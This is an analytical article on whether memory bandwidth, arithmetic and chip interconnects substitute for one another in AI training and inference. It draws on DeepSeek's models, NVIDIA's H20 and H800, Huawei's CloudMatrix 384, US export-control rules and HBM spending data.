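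DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has a much smaller cache than V4-Flash, but 552 billion weights instead of 284 billion. At 4 bits each, the extra weights take up 134 GB. The smaller cache saves about 2.7 GB on a conversation of a million tokens, so the new model uses less memory overall only when an operator keeps more than about 50 such conversations in memory at once.

Mixture-of-experts models also put more load on the links between chips, because the experts usually sit on different chips and each token must be sent to the ones it uses. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sending a token to an expert and returning the result takes 3 bytes for each number in the token's internal representation, while the expert performs 18,432 FLOPs for each of those numbers. The transfer can be completely overlapped with computation as long as the chip performs no more than 6,144 FLOPs for each byte its links can carry. Each GB/s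 of link bandwidth is therefore enough to support 6.1 trillion FLOP/s. *DeepSeek-V4* advises chip makers to aim for this balance because additional bandwidth has diminishing returns.

By this rule, a Rubin running at its 8-bit peak of 17.5 quadrillion FLOP/s would need about 2.8 TB/s, which is most of its link bandwidth. An H100 would need only 0.32 of its 0.9 TB/s. Reaching the balance point requires good software. DeepSeek's engineers split the experts into small groups, so that one group calculates while data for the next is in transit. This made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong programs that didn't overlap the steps.

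Reasoning models also add to the demand for memory, because their long chains of intermediate thoughts lengthen decode and enlarge the cache. Ma and Patterson list mixture-of-experts, reasoning, long contexts, retrieved documents and the use of images and video as trends that need more memory capacity and bandwidth. The only trend on their list that mainly needs arithmetic is diffusion, in which a model produces a whole output at once and refines it over several rounds. If diffusion worked as well as decode for text, designers could replace much of the memory traffic with arithmetic, but they would have to switch to a different kind of model rather than improve the software for the existing one.

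### Substitution in the short run and the long run

How easily one input can replace another depends on how much engineers can change. For a fixed program on a finished chip, σ is 0 with full overlap and 1/2 with no overlap. If a programmer can rewrite the program, σ between fast memory and bandwidth is 1 in matrix multiplication, but σ between arithmetic and bandwidth is still 0 once traffic has reached Hong and Kung's bound. A designer who can also train a new model can choose one with different matrices that needs fewer bytes and more FLOPs.

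Economists would describe each program as a fixed recipe: when bandwidth is short, adding other inputs doesn't raise its output. An operator with many recipes that use inputs in different proportions can switch between them as bandwidth gets scarcer, so the whole set behaves like a production function with a higher σ. New recipes also arrive faster than new chips. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI+HW 2035* that AI changes within months and hardware over years, so much of the adjustment to an unbalanced chip can happen while that chip is still in use.

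The long-run σ is hard to estimate because bytes per token can fall over several years either when engineers use more arithmetic to save memory or when they find a design that needs less of everything. The individual exchange rates suggest that substitution between arithmetic and bandwidth accounts for the smaller part of the fall. Speculative decoding gives perhaps a two- to fourfold gain before it runs out of spare arithmetic, and FlashAttention is already close to the proven limit for exact attention. The 437-fold reduction in DeepSeek's cache came mainly from storing less, and the latest model in that series also needs less arithmetic per token at long contexts than its predecessor. Forecasts may therefore depend less on the long-run σ than on how long designers can keep reducing bytes per token.

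## Can more chips make up for slow memory or slow links?

Every additional chip brings its own memory and bandwidth, so an operator who needs twice as much memory bandwidth can buy twice as many chips, even if chip makers never improve memory. Doubling both arithmetic and bandwidth doubles output even if the two must be used in fixed proportions and one is scarce. But this doesn't substitute arithmetic for bandwidth, because the operator pays for more of everything, including arithmetic capacity that already sits idle. It also works only as long as the chips don't have to wait for one another.

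### More chips for more users

Different users' requests are independent, so once a group of chips can hold a model, a second group can serve other users without needing to communicate with the first. Throughput then grows in proportion to the number of groups.

Up to that point, adding chips can increase output more than proportionally. In the earlier example with 8,192 tokens of context, eight linked H100s sharing one copy of the weights generated 17,800 tokens per second, ignoring delays between chips. Eight separate H100s, each with its own copy, would generate only about 2,400, because the extra copies would take up memory that could hold the caches of more requests.

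Operators with few users waste the largest share of their chips' computing capacity waiting for memory. The 2023 post *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* considers a model with 1.6 trillion one-byte weights, which needs 20 H100s to fit in memory. Together the chips take 27 ms to read the weights, but the arithmetic for a single user takes only about 0.05 ms, or 0.2% of that time. At 700 watts per chip, the group can draw 14 kilowatts to generate 37 tokens per second. The post estimates that good utilisation requires about 1,000 simultaneous users, or at least 144,000 people if each uses the service for ten minutes a day.

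*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) describes the extra arithmetic capacity as a forced purchase. The model determines how much memory the buyer needs, and on today's accelerators that memory comes with far more arithmetic capacity than decoding for one user can use.

### More chips for a faster answer

Serving users from separate groups of chips doesn't speed up any single answer. To do that, the operator has to split the model over more chips, so that each reads a smaller share of the weights. Each chip then calculates only part of every layer's result, and the chips must add their parts together before continuing. If they do this twice per layer, a model with 80 layers needs 160 synchronisations per token. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimate that one such exchange among eight GPUs in a server takes about 10 microseconds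 (µs).

For 70 GB of weights on N chips with 3.35 TB/s each, the time per token is:

T = 70 GB / (N × 3.35 TB/s) + 160 × 10 µs

The table applies this to a single user, ignoring the KV cache and assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A single chip needs no synchronisation.

| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Synchronising (ms) | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
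| 1 | 20.9 | 0 | 48 | $12 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 237 | $19 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 344 | $26 |
| 64 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 519 | $68 |
| 128 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 567 | $125 |

Going from 8 chips to 64 multiplies total memory bandwidth by eight but speed by only 2.2. Synchronising alone takes 1.6 ms per token, so no number of chips can exceed 625 tokens per second, which is another example of Amdahl's law. On 64 chips, doubling every chip's memory bandwidth would make the answer 9% faster, while halving the synchronisation delay would make it 71% faster.

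Real chips also lose time launching each operation, as the H100 does in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*. Splitting a model over more chips doesn't shorten that delay.

A constant delay of 10 µs is optimistic for large groups, because messages have to pass through more chips. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) starts with a simple model in which the chips form a grid and synchronise along its rows and columns four times per layer. With N chips, each synchronisation takes 2 × (√N − 1) hops of about 1 µs each. Speed therefore peaks at a certain group size and falls beyond it. For Llama 3-70B in 16-bit, the peak is 234 tokens per second on 26 H100s. For the 8-bit model in the table, the same formula gives 264 tokens per second on 8 chips, 310 on 16 and only 208 on 64.

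If the operator always chooses the best group size, and that group is large, the shortest possible time per token is roughly:

T ≈ 3 × S^(2/3) × R^(1/3)

Here R is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and S is the delay of one hop times the number of synchronisations per token. Doubling memory bandwidth halves R and raises the top speed by 26%, while halving the hop delay halves S and raises the top speed by 59%.

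In this formula, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between memory bandwidth and fast synchronisation depends on whether the number of chips in the group is fixed. With a fixed number, reading time and synchronisation time add up, so σ is 1/2. It rises to about 1 when the operator can also choose the number of chips, because the two then multiply. More chips can therefore make up for slow memory, but it takes many more of them. In a more detailed version of Erdil's model, 24 H100s reach 152 tokens per second with 8-bit weights, while 102 V100s, each with about a quarter of an H100's memory bandwidth, reach 105 tokens per second.

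The simple model fits some real measurements well. Groq's chips read their memory about 24 times as fast as an H100, so the cube-root rule predicts that they will produce answers 2.9 times as fast. In 2024 data that Erdil cites, the fastest Groq service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest one on NVIDIA chips. Memory bandwidth roughly doubled with each new NVIDIA generation from the V100 to the H100, but in Erdil's detailed model, the speed available at a given cost per token rose by only about 25% each time.

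Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), most of them at NVIDIA, are much more optimistic about large groups of chips. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, they model chips with 4 TB/s of bandwidth and calculate that one user of Llama 3-70B could get 486 tokens per second on 8 chips, about 1,200 on 32 and 2,100 on 128.

Most of the disagreement is about the delay. Davies and colleagues assume 0.2 µs per synchronisation in small groups and 1.5 µs in groups of more than 16 chips, based on the fastest links in other kinds of machines. They also leave out software overhead. Erdil's detailed model starts at 6.8 µs, a figure from NVIDIA's own communication software, and adds more for larger groups. The higher speeds are best read as what would be possible with much faster synchronisation. Even Davies and colleagues find that additional memory bandwidth is largely wasted unless delays stay around 1 µs.

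More link bandwidth would hardly help a single user. In one of Erdil's examples, sending the partial results for 100 requests takes about 16 µs per synchronisation. For one request, the message is a hundredth the size and takes about 0.16 µs, far less than the fixed delay. Ma and Patterson's claim that latency matters more than bandwidth is therefore strongest for small batches, while both matter at a batch size of 100.

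Proposed ways to reduce communication delays include networks with fewer hops, switches that add up partial results on the way, and chips that put small incoming messages straight into on-chip memory. A chip could also use an earlier result instead of waiting for a late message, if the answers remain good enough. More memory per chip would also help, since a model that fits on fewer chips needs fewer hops between them.

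### Splitting a training run

Developers split training across chips in four main ways. In data parallelism, each group of chips has a copy of the model and processes different examples. After every step, the groups average their corrections to the weights. Tensor parallelism divides each layer's matrices among chips, as in the decode example. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip different layers, and each chip passes its results to the next. Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Large runs combine several of these methods because that requires less communication than splitting the work very finely in one way.

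Each method has an overhead that grows with the number of chips. A simple pipeline with 8 stages is idle 47% of the time when the batch is split into 8 pieces, because the later stages wait for the first piece to reach them. With 64 pieces the idle share falls to 10%, but with smaller pieces the chips reread their weights more often and do less arithmetic per byte.

Splitting a matrix multiplication across more chips increases communication relative to arithmetic. Each chip's share is like a block, with arithmetic proportional to its volume and data transfer proportional to its surface. With eight times as many chips, each block has an eighth of the volume but a quarter of the surface, so each chip has to send twice as many bytes per FLOP.

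Current training runs have some room before this matters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a typical matrix multiplication in training takes 1 to 10 ms on one GPU, compared with delays of around 10 µs. To measure this room, they simulated training runs of increasing size and searched for the best way to split each one. They assumed that a run has to finish in three months, that developers train on about 20 tokens per weight, and that chips never fail. The simulated chips are H100s in servers of eight, with a slower network between servers.

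For dense models trained on H100s, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. When this figure was published, it was about a hundred times the size of the largest training run, and three years away at the growth rate of the time.

The older A100 keeps its utilisation for slightly larger training runs, up to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, probably because an H100 server has about 3.2 times the arithmetic of an A100 server but only twice the network bandwidth. Links that improve slowly can therefore bring the limit closer. The lower threshold doesn't make the H100 a worse choice, because any given run still needs fewer H100s than A100s.

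Past the threshold, adding chips still increases the work done if bandwidth is the bottleneck, because more chips bring more bandwidth. Utilisation falls only with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips would do four to five times as much work. If latency is the bottleneck, adding chips doesn't increase the work done.

Latency limits how much training a cluster of any size can do in three months. A model with 100 blocks, each with two matrix multiplications, needs 400 operations in sequence per training step, counting the forward and backward passes. At a minimum of 9 µs each, a step takes at least 3.6 ms, so about 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. With 4 million tokens per step, the run can process 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train a model with 430 trillion weights at 20 tokens per weight. The limit is therefore about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs.

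Many developers now train smaller models on more tokens to make them cheaper to run. That lowers the limit, because the model shrinks while the number of tokens that fit into three months stays the same. With 100 tokens per weight instead of 20, the limit would fall to a fifth of its value.

The largest uncertainty is the batch size. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how to change the weights, but beyond a critical size, extra examples add little. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formulas, both limits grow with the square of the batch size, so doubling the critical size would allow runs four times as large.

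In their main estimate, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. DeepSeek's researchers have reported growth closer to the cube root. If that holds for much larger models, utilisation would start to fall only at 3 × 10³³ FLOPs instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic, but a difference of five orders of magnitude makes their threshold a weak basis for forecasts until someone measures how the critical batch size grows in very large runs.

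Cost may limit training runs before latency does. By one estimate, a run of 10³⁰ FLOPs, a twentieth of the latency limit, would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. At the same prices, a run at the bandwidth threshold would cost more than $20 billion.

### Larger groups of linked chips

In those simulations, most of the problems arise when data leaves the server. An H100 can receive 450 GB/s from other GPUs in the same server, but only 50 GB/s from other servers. NVIDIA has since introduced racks that use its fast NVLink connections to join 72 GPUs instead of eight. A rack of 72 B200s has almost 14 TB of memory and 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so it can hold very large models and keep much more of their traffic on fast links.

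For a single user, the gain from adding chips depends on how long they take to synchronise. The 72 chips could read 70 GB of weights in 0.12 ms, but if each synchronisation still took 10 µs, speed would still be limited to 625 tokens per second. Larger models have more to gain from extra chips because they spend more time reading weights. For the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Davies and colleagues find that 128 chips with slow synchronisation beat eight chips with very fast synchronisation.

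For training, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated an extreme version in which NVLink speeds reach every chip in the cluster:

| Network of H100s | Dense run at which utilisation falls (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| Servers of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Servers of eight, all delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all chips, all delays ten times shorter | 5 × 10³¹ |

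Shorter delays alone raise the threshold fivefold and faster links alone twentyfold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold. Bandwidth and latency are strong complements here, since once one stops being the bottleneck, the other soon becomes it. Racks of 72 go only part of the way to the third row, because the connections between racks are still slower.

### Training with rare communication

The simulations also assume that all chips synchronise their weights after every training step. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, doesn't require this. Several groups of chips, called learners, each train their own copy of the model on different data for many steps. The learners then average the changes in their weights and apply the result to a shared copy, from which they all continue. If they synchronise every 100 steps, they send a hundredth as much data as they would by synchronising after every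 step.

The original DiLoCo method still sent everything at once, so the links needed the same peak bandwidth as before. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divided the weights into parts and sent them at different times while training continued. Its groups of chips still had to stay synchronized, so one slow or broken group could hold up the rest.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that dependence. A central program collects updates from whichever learners are ready and leaves out the others until they catch up. In the paper's tests, eight learners synchronised each of the model's 24 parts once every 24 steps, which needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data-parallel training.

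To measure the cost in quality, they trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens both ways, then gave both versions the same further training. These are the scores without hardware failures:

| Test | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Text average, before further training | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Image average, before further training | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 21.4 | 18.6 |
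| Several languages (GMMLU) | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.8 | 35.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 22.0 | 22.6 |

The averages barely differ, but the knowledge score fell by almost 3 points and the mathematics score rose by almost 12. Rare communication is unlikely to make a model so much better at mathematics, and differences this large in both directions suggest that the tests are too noisy to rule out a small penalty. Acker and colleagues (2025) found that their version of DiLoCo produced worse models than ordinary training, a result that Douillard and colleagues acknowledge and contrast with their own.

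Loosely connected learners also handle chip failures better, an advantage Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left out. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster, training with eight learners used 88% of the available chip time for useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can shrink when chips fail and grow again when they return.

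The method can also use chips that are available only some of the time. In an experiment with a 2-billion-weight model, temporarily quadrupling the number of learners cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary training with the same extra chips.

Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, less than a thousandth of the link bandwidth of one H100. At 2 bytes per weight, sending the whole model once would take 38 to 96 seconds, which is far too slow to do after every step.

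Communicating less often reduces the load only on the links between learners. Inside each learner, chips still exchange partial results at every layer, and training steps still run one after another. DiLoCo can therefore raise the run size at which bandwidth becomes a problem, but it doesn't change the latency limit unless the learners together can make good use of larger batches.

Douillard and colleagues report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, which is encouraging because the largest runs would need it most. But their comparison on the 5-billion-weight model used about 3 × 10²² FLOPs, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall at a run several hundred thousand times larger.

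## What happened when export rules cut one input and left the others?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. NVIDIA responded with versions of the H100 that had less of whichever input the rules measured. Comparing these chips comes close to an experiment on complementarity, in which one input changes and the others stay roughly the same. The H800 had slower links, while the H20 had much less arithmetic and slightly more memory:

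| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 990 | 990 | 148 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Links within a server (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| 16-bit ridge point (FLOPs per byte) | 295 | 295 | 37 |

The export rules are seriously flawed as experiments because engineers who received a weaker chip wrote different software for it and sometimes designed different models. The results therefore partly measure how well people worked around the restricted input.

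### Training DeepSeek-V3 with slower links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. The chips communicate over NVLink within a server and over InfiniBand between servers, and InfiniBand carries only 50 GB/s per chip in each direction. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and DeepSeek spread its experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so most tokens had to travel to other servers and back in every layer.

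This communication took about as long as the arithmetic, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass of one piece of the batch with the backward pass of another, so that calculation for one can run during communication for the other. They report that nearly all of the communication then overlapped with calculation.

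Overlapping communication with calculation required more of other inputs. DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's weights, which uses more memory. To keep the links busy, DeepSeek also assigned 20 of each chip's 132 cores, about 15%, to communication instead of calculation.

The engineers also reduced the data to send. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts in a layer. It crosses InfiniBand once for each server that holds any of those eight, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips. Eight experts picked at random would sit on 5.3 servers on average. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers, which cuts the traffic between servers by roughly a quarter.

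Lower precision helped with both arithmetic and links. Most matrix multiplications used 8-bit numbers, which doubled the chip's peak speed compared with 16-bit numbers. Sending tokens to the experts in 8 bits instead of 16 halved the traffic in that direction, although the results came back in 16 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

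The full training took 2.79 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. These figures exclude earlier research and trial runs, so they leave out most of the cost of working out how to use the H800 well.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports utilisation of 43.7% of the chip's 16-bit peak, or 38.9% if only the necessary half of the attention table is counted. Both figures overstate utilisation because much of the arithmetic ran in 8-bit, where the peak is twice as high. Utilisation was 19 to 22% of the 8-bit peak. The chips also spent about 10% of each training step waiting for other stages of the pipeline.

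The export rule reduced NVLink speed, but that probably explains little of this program's low utilisation. NVLink on the H800 could deliver about 160 GB/s in practice, 3.2 times as much as InfiniBand. It could therefore pass each arriving token to 3.2 experts without falling behind, and V3 needed an average of only two per server. The tighter limit was InfiniBand, which the rule did not restrict. An H100's faster NVLink would have added spare capacity inside the server, but data from other servers would have arrived no sooner.

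Faster NVLink might still have allowed a better program. Zhao and colleagues avoided tensor parallelism in training because it was inefficient at the H800's link speed, and engineers with H100s would have had that option. DeepSeek published no comparable run on H100s, so the value of that option is unknown. For the finished program, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between NVLink bandwidth and arithmetic may well have been close to zero, with more bandwidth available than the program needed. DeepSeek had made the harder adjustment to slower links earlier, when it chose the model and the schedule.

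The run was also too small to test whether slow links limit the largest training runs. It used about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, less than 1/5,000 of the compute at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall on H100s. DeepSeek had designed a network for up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints kept the cluster to just over 2,000. The number of chips may have limited DeepSeek more than the links between them did.

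### The H20 and the loss of arithmetic

The H20 is a better test of the memory-wall argument, because it has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth. If arithmetic and bandwidth are strong complements, the H20 should train models and process prompts at about a seventh of the H100's speed, but generate answers about as fast.

The roofline formulas from the earlier H100 example make this more precise. For the model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, they give:

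| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, one user, short context (tokens per second) | 48 | 57 |
| Eight chips, full batch, 8,192 tokens of context (tokens per second) | 17,800 | 14,700 |
| Eight chips, prefill of 8,192 tokens (milliseconds) | 78 | 522 |

With one user, the H20 decodes faster than the H100 because it reads the weights faster. With a full batch, arithmetic limits the H20, which has one seventh of the H100's arithmetic capacity. It is still only 18% slower, because the H100 leaves most of that capacity unused during decode.

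Controlled tests on other chips support both halves of the prediction. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) varied the clock speed of an H200's cores, which changes arithmetic speed on an otherwise identical chip. It found that a lower clock slowed the main matrix operations in prefill, but in single-user decode the same kind of operation was limited by memory at any clock speed. This evidence is cleaner than what the export rules provide because the software didn't change.

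Extra memory bandwidth helps little during prefill. According to *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026), four models running on an A100 left about 97% of its memory bandwidth idle with 4,096-token prompts and more than 99% idle with 16,384-token prompts. The H20's 4 TB/s would therefore do almost nothing to make up for its slow arithmetic during prefill.

But prefill might slow down by less than the drop in peak FLOP/s. *SPAD* (2025) simulated an H100 with 40% less memory bandwidth and found that prefill took 17% longer, mainly because steps such as softmax move a lot of data for little arithmetic. This implies that about a quarter of the original prefill time depended on bandwidth. If only the other three quarters slowed down on an H20, prefill would take about 5 times as long as on an H100, rather than the 6.7 times implied by peak FLOP/s. *SPAD* also simulated a chip with less arithmetic capacity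 and the H100's full bandwidth, which kept 97% of the H100's decode performance.

How much capacity a whole service loses by using H20s instead of H100s depends on its mix of prompts and answers. Based on the figures in the table, eight H100s can serve 5.2 times as many requests as eight H20s when users send 8,192-token prompts and get 500-token answers. If the answers are 5,000 tokens long and 90% of each prompt is already in the cache, the ratio falls to 1.4. Reasoning models and coding agents have moved much of the work toward this second case, which made the H20 more useful for inference than one would expect from its FLOP/s.

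Software can also widen the H100's lead over the H20, and the lead grows as engineers get better at replacing bandwidth with arithmetic. In the earlier example, speculative decoding used spare arithmetic to raise the output of eight H100s at full batch to about 60,000 tokens per second. Eight H20s have no spare arithmetic at that batch size, so speculative decoding wouldn't help them, and their output would be about a quarter of the H100s' instead of four fifths.

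DeepSeek-V3's own attention suits the H20 badly for a similar reason. Its 128 attention heads share a compressed cache entry of 576 numbers per layer, or 1,152 bytes in 16-bit. The chip performs about 279,000 FLOPs on each entry, or 242 per byte, which is just below the H100's ridge point of 295 but far above the H20's 37. Bandwidth therefore limits the H100 to 810 trillion FLOP/s on this attention, while compute limits the H20 to 148 trillion. The H20 would be 5.5 times slower on this part of decode, despite its faster memory.

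Decode therefore needs bandwidth and not arithmetic in many models, but this isn't true of all models. The same compressed cache takes only 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, so DeepSeek had good reasons to accept the extra arithmetic.

Training would slow the most. DeepSeek-V3's main training run took about 54 days on 2,048 H800s. On the same number of H20s, it would take about a year if speed fell in proportion to peak FLOP/s. The actual time might be somewhat shorter, because slower arithmetic leaves more time to overlap communication with computation and would free some of the cores that handled communication.

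### CloudMatrix 384: more chips and faster links

US rules restrict Huawei differently, by limiting its access to the most advanced chip factories. Huawei responded with a system that joins 384 Ascend 910 chips over optical links and fills 16 racks. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% below bandwidth within a server, and that crossing to another server adds less than a microsecond of delay.

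Links this fast matter most for mixture-of-experts models. Zhao and colleagues calculate that when DeepSeek-V3 runs on servers joined by InfiniBand and each chip handles 32 tokens at a time, communication alone limits each user to 67 tokens per second. The 900 GB/s links in NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack would raise that limit to about 1,200.

The second figure doesn't include latency. Zhao and colleagues measured about 3.3 microseconds for a small message over NVLink. Adding that to each exchange would roughly halve the limit, to about 600 tokens per second. A similar delay on InfiniBand would lower the first figure only slightly.

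Huawei ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same structure as V3, and spread the experts over as many as 320 processor dies (each Ascend 910 contains two). Zuo and colleagues compare the results with DeepSeek's own service on H800s:

| | Ascend 910 in CloudMatrix 384 | H800 in DeepSeek's service |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill (tokens per second per chip) | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Decode (tokens per second per chip) | 1,943 | 1,850 |

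The comparison is uneven because Huawei's figures come from a benchmark with 4,096-token prompts, while DeepSeek's are averages from a service with real users. The prefill gap in particular probably reflects differences between the tests more than differences between the chips. Huawei's efficiency figures imply that an Ascend 910 peaks at about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly three quarters of an H800's peak.

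The similar decode speeds are easier to believe. SemiAnalysis puts the Ascend 910's memory bandwidth at 3.2 TB/s, 4% below the H800's, so under the roofline model the two chips should decode at about the same speed if memory bandwidth is the limit. Huawei's chips reached about 33% of their peak in prefill and 10% in decode, counting only the arithmetic that uses the model's weights.

Those decode results were measured with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, which gives each user at least 20 tokens per second. When Huawei's engineers required less than 15 milliseconds, throughput per chip fell by 72%, to 538 tokens per second. Each chip could then handle only about 8 requests at once instead of 97, so each reading of the weights served far fewer requests.

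CloudMatrix 384 changes the chips, the links and the number of chips together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one input. It does show that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes much more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system draws about four times as much power as NVIDIA's rack of 72 B200-class GPUs, while providing about 1.7 times the FLOP/s and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. That is about 2.3 times as much power per FLOP/s and nearly twice as much per unit of memory bandwidth.

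Building more CloudMatrix 384 systems also requires more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each system has 384 Ascend 910 chips with eight HBM stacks apiece, or 3,072 stacks in total. A country that can't import HBM or make enough of it can't build many of these systems, however much electricity it has.

### From counting arithmetic to counting bandwidth

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded an arithmetic threshold and also had at least 600 GB/s of link bandwidth. This made some sense if arithmetic and link bandwidth were strong complements, because a chip with slow links would then be much less useful for large training runs. NVIDIA could comply by reducing only the link bandwidth, and it did so with the H800.

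A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes these rules, revised the controls. It dropped the link test and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and a measure of performance per unit of chip area. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832 in either 8-bit or 16-bit, because halving the number of bits doubles its peak speed. The H800 now exceeded the main limit of 4,800. The H20 scored 2,368, and the rule placed no limit on its memory bandwidth.

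In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on HBM itself. They covered memory stacks above a certain bandwidth per square millimetre, but not stacks already packaged with a processor. Chinese chip makers could no longer freely import HBM for their own accelerators, but their customers could still buy it inside Nvidia's H20.

That changed in April 2025, when the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. By the summer, the government had agreed to grant licences in exchange for a share of the revenue. It imposed the April requirement because arithmetic performance is a weak measure of inference capacity, but it agreed to grant licences more because of trade policy than because of any new view of how chips work.

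The written export thresholds began to include memory bandwidth in January 2026. On 8 December 2025, President Trump had announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100, but more memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, with a presumption of denial for chips that exceed either limit. The 25% US tariff on certain advanced chips also uses both measures, according to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*.

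The rule limits arithmetic and memory bandwidth separately, which stops chip makers from giving up arithmetic to offer more bandwidth, as NVIDIA did with the H20. A chip just under both limits would have 81% of the B200's memory bandwidth and 58% of its 8-bit arithmetic, so it would be closer to the B200 in decode than in training. Exporters must also report link bandwidth and memory capacity, but the rule sets no maximum for either.

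Per-chip limits also don't stop a buyer from using more chips. Two H200s have 20% more memory bandwidth than one B200 and 88% of its 8-bit arithmetic throughput. The January rule addresses this by capping shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States.

The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), again targets only arithmetic. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-owned buyers. Its summary lists no change to the January limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, so they appear to remain in force as of December 2026.

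The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for remote access at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, summed over all the chips that serve remote customers in a data centre or a group of linked ones. About 760 H100s would reach that limit with 2,500 TB/s of combined memory bandwidth, and about 2,400 A100s would reach it with 4,900 TB/s. The two clusters are roughly equivalent for training, so a limit on arithmetic treats them correctly there, but the A100s could deliver almost twice as much in decode. The Bureau says it wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models, and TPP is a much better measure of a cluster's capacity for training than for running them.

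## How do chip makers and buyers respond when one input is scarce?

Export rules made arithmetic scarce for buyers in China. Since 2025, AI companies everywhere have been short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and no rule governs how they respond. Their spending and new designs give some evidence of how far other inputs can replace HBM.

### What HBM's share of spending shows

Epoch AI estimates what NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on the parts of their AI chips. The total rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. The shares changed as follows:

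| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Logic (the processor dies) | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging (joining processor and HBM) | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

The estimates leave out networking equipment, so they don't show whether links between chips are taking a larger share too. Epoch AI also had to base the estimates on assumed prices and quantities, because chip designers don't publish what they pay.

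For every dollar spent on the other parts, designers spent $1.08 on HBM at the start and $1.70 at the end, a rise of 1.57×. If the weights in the CES function stay constant, the cost-share formula gives the change in HBM's relative price that would produce this rise:

| Elasticity σ | Required change in HBM's relative price |
|---|---|
| 0 (Leontief) | 1.57× |
| 0.5 | 2.5× |
| 0.9 | 92× |
| 2 | 0.64× |

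A rise in HBM's share of spending therefore fits complementarity if HBM became relatively more expensive, but would point to substitutes if it became relatively cheaper. If σ = 1, a price change would not alter the share.

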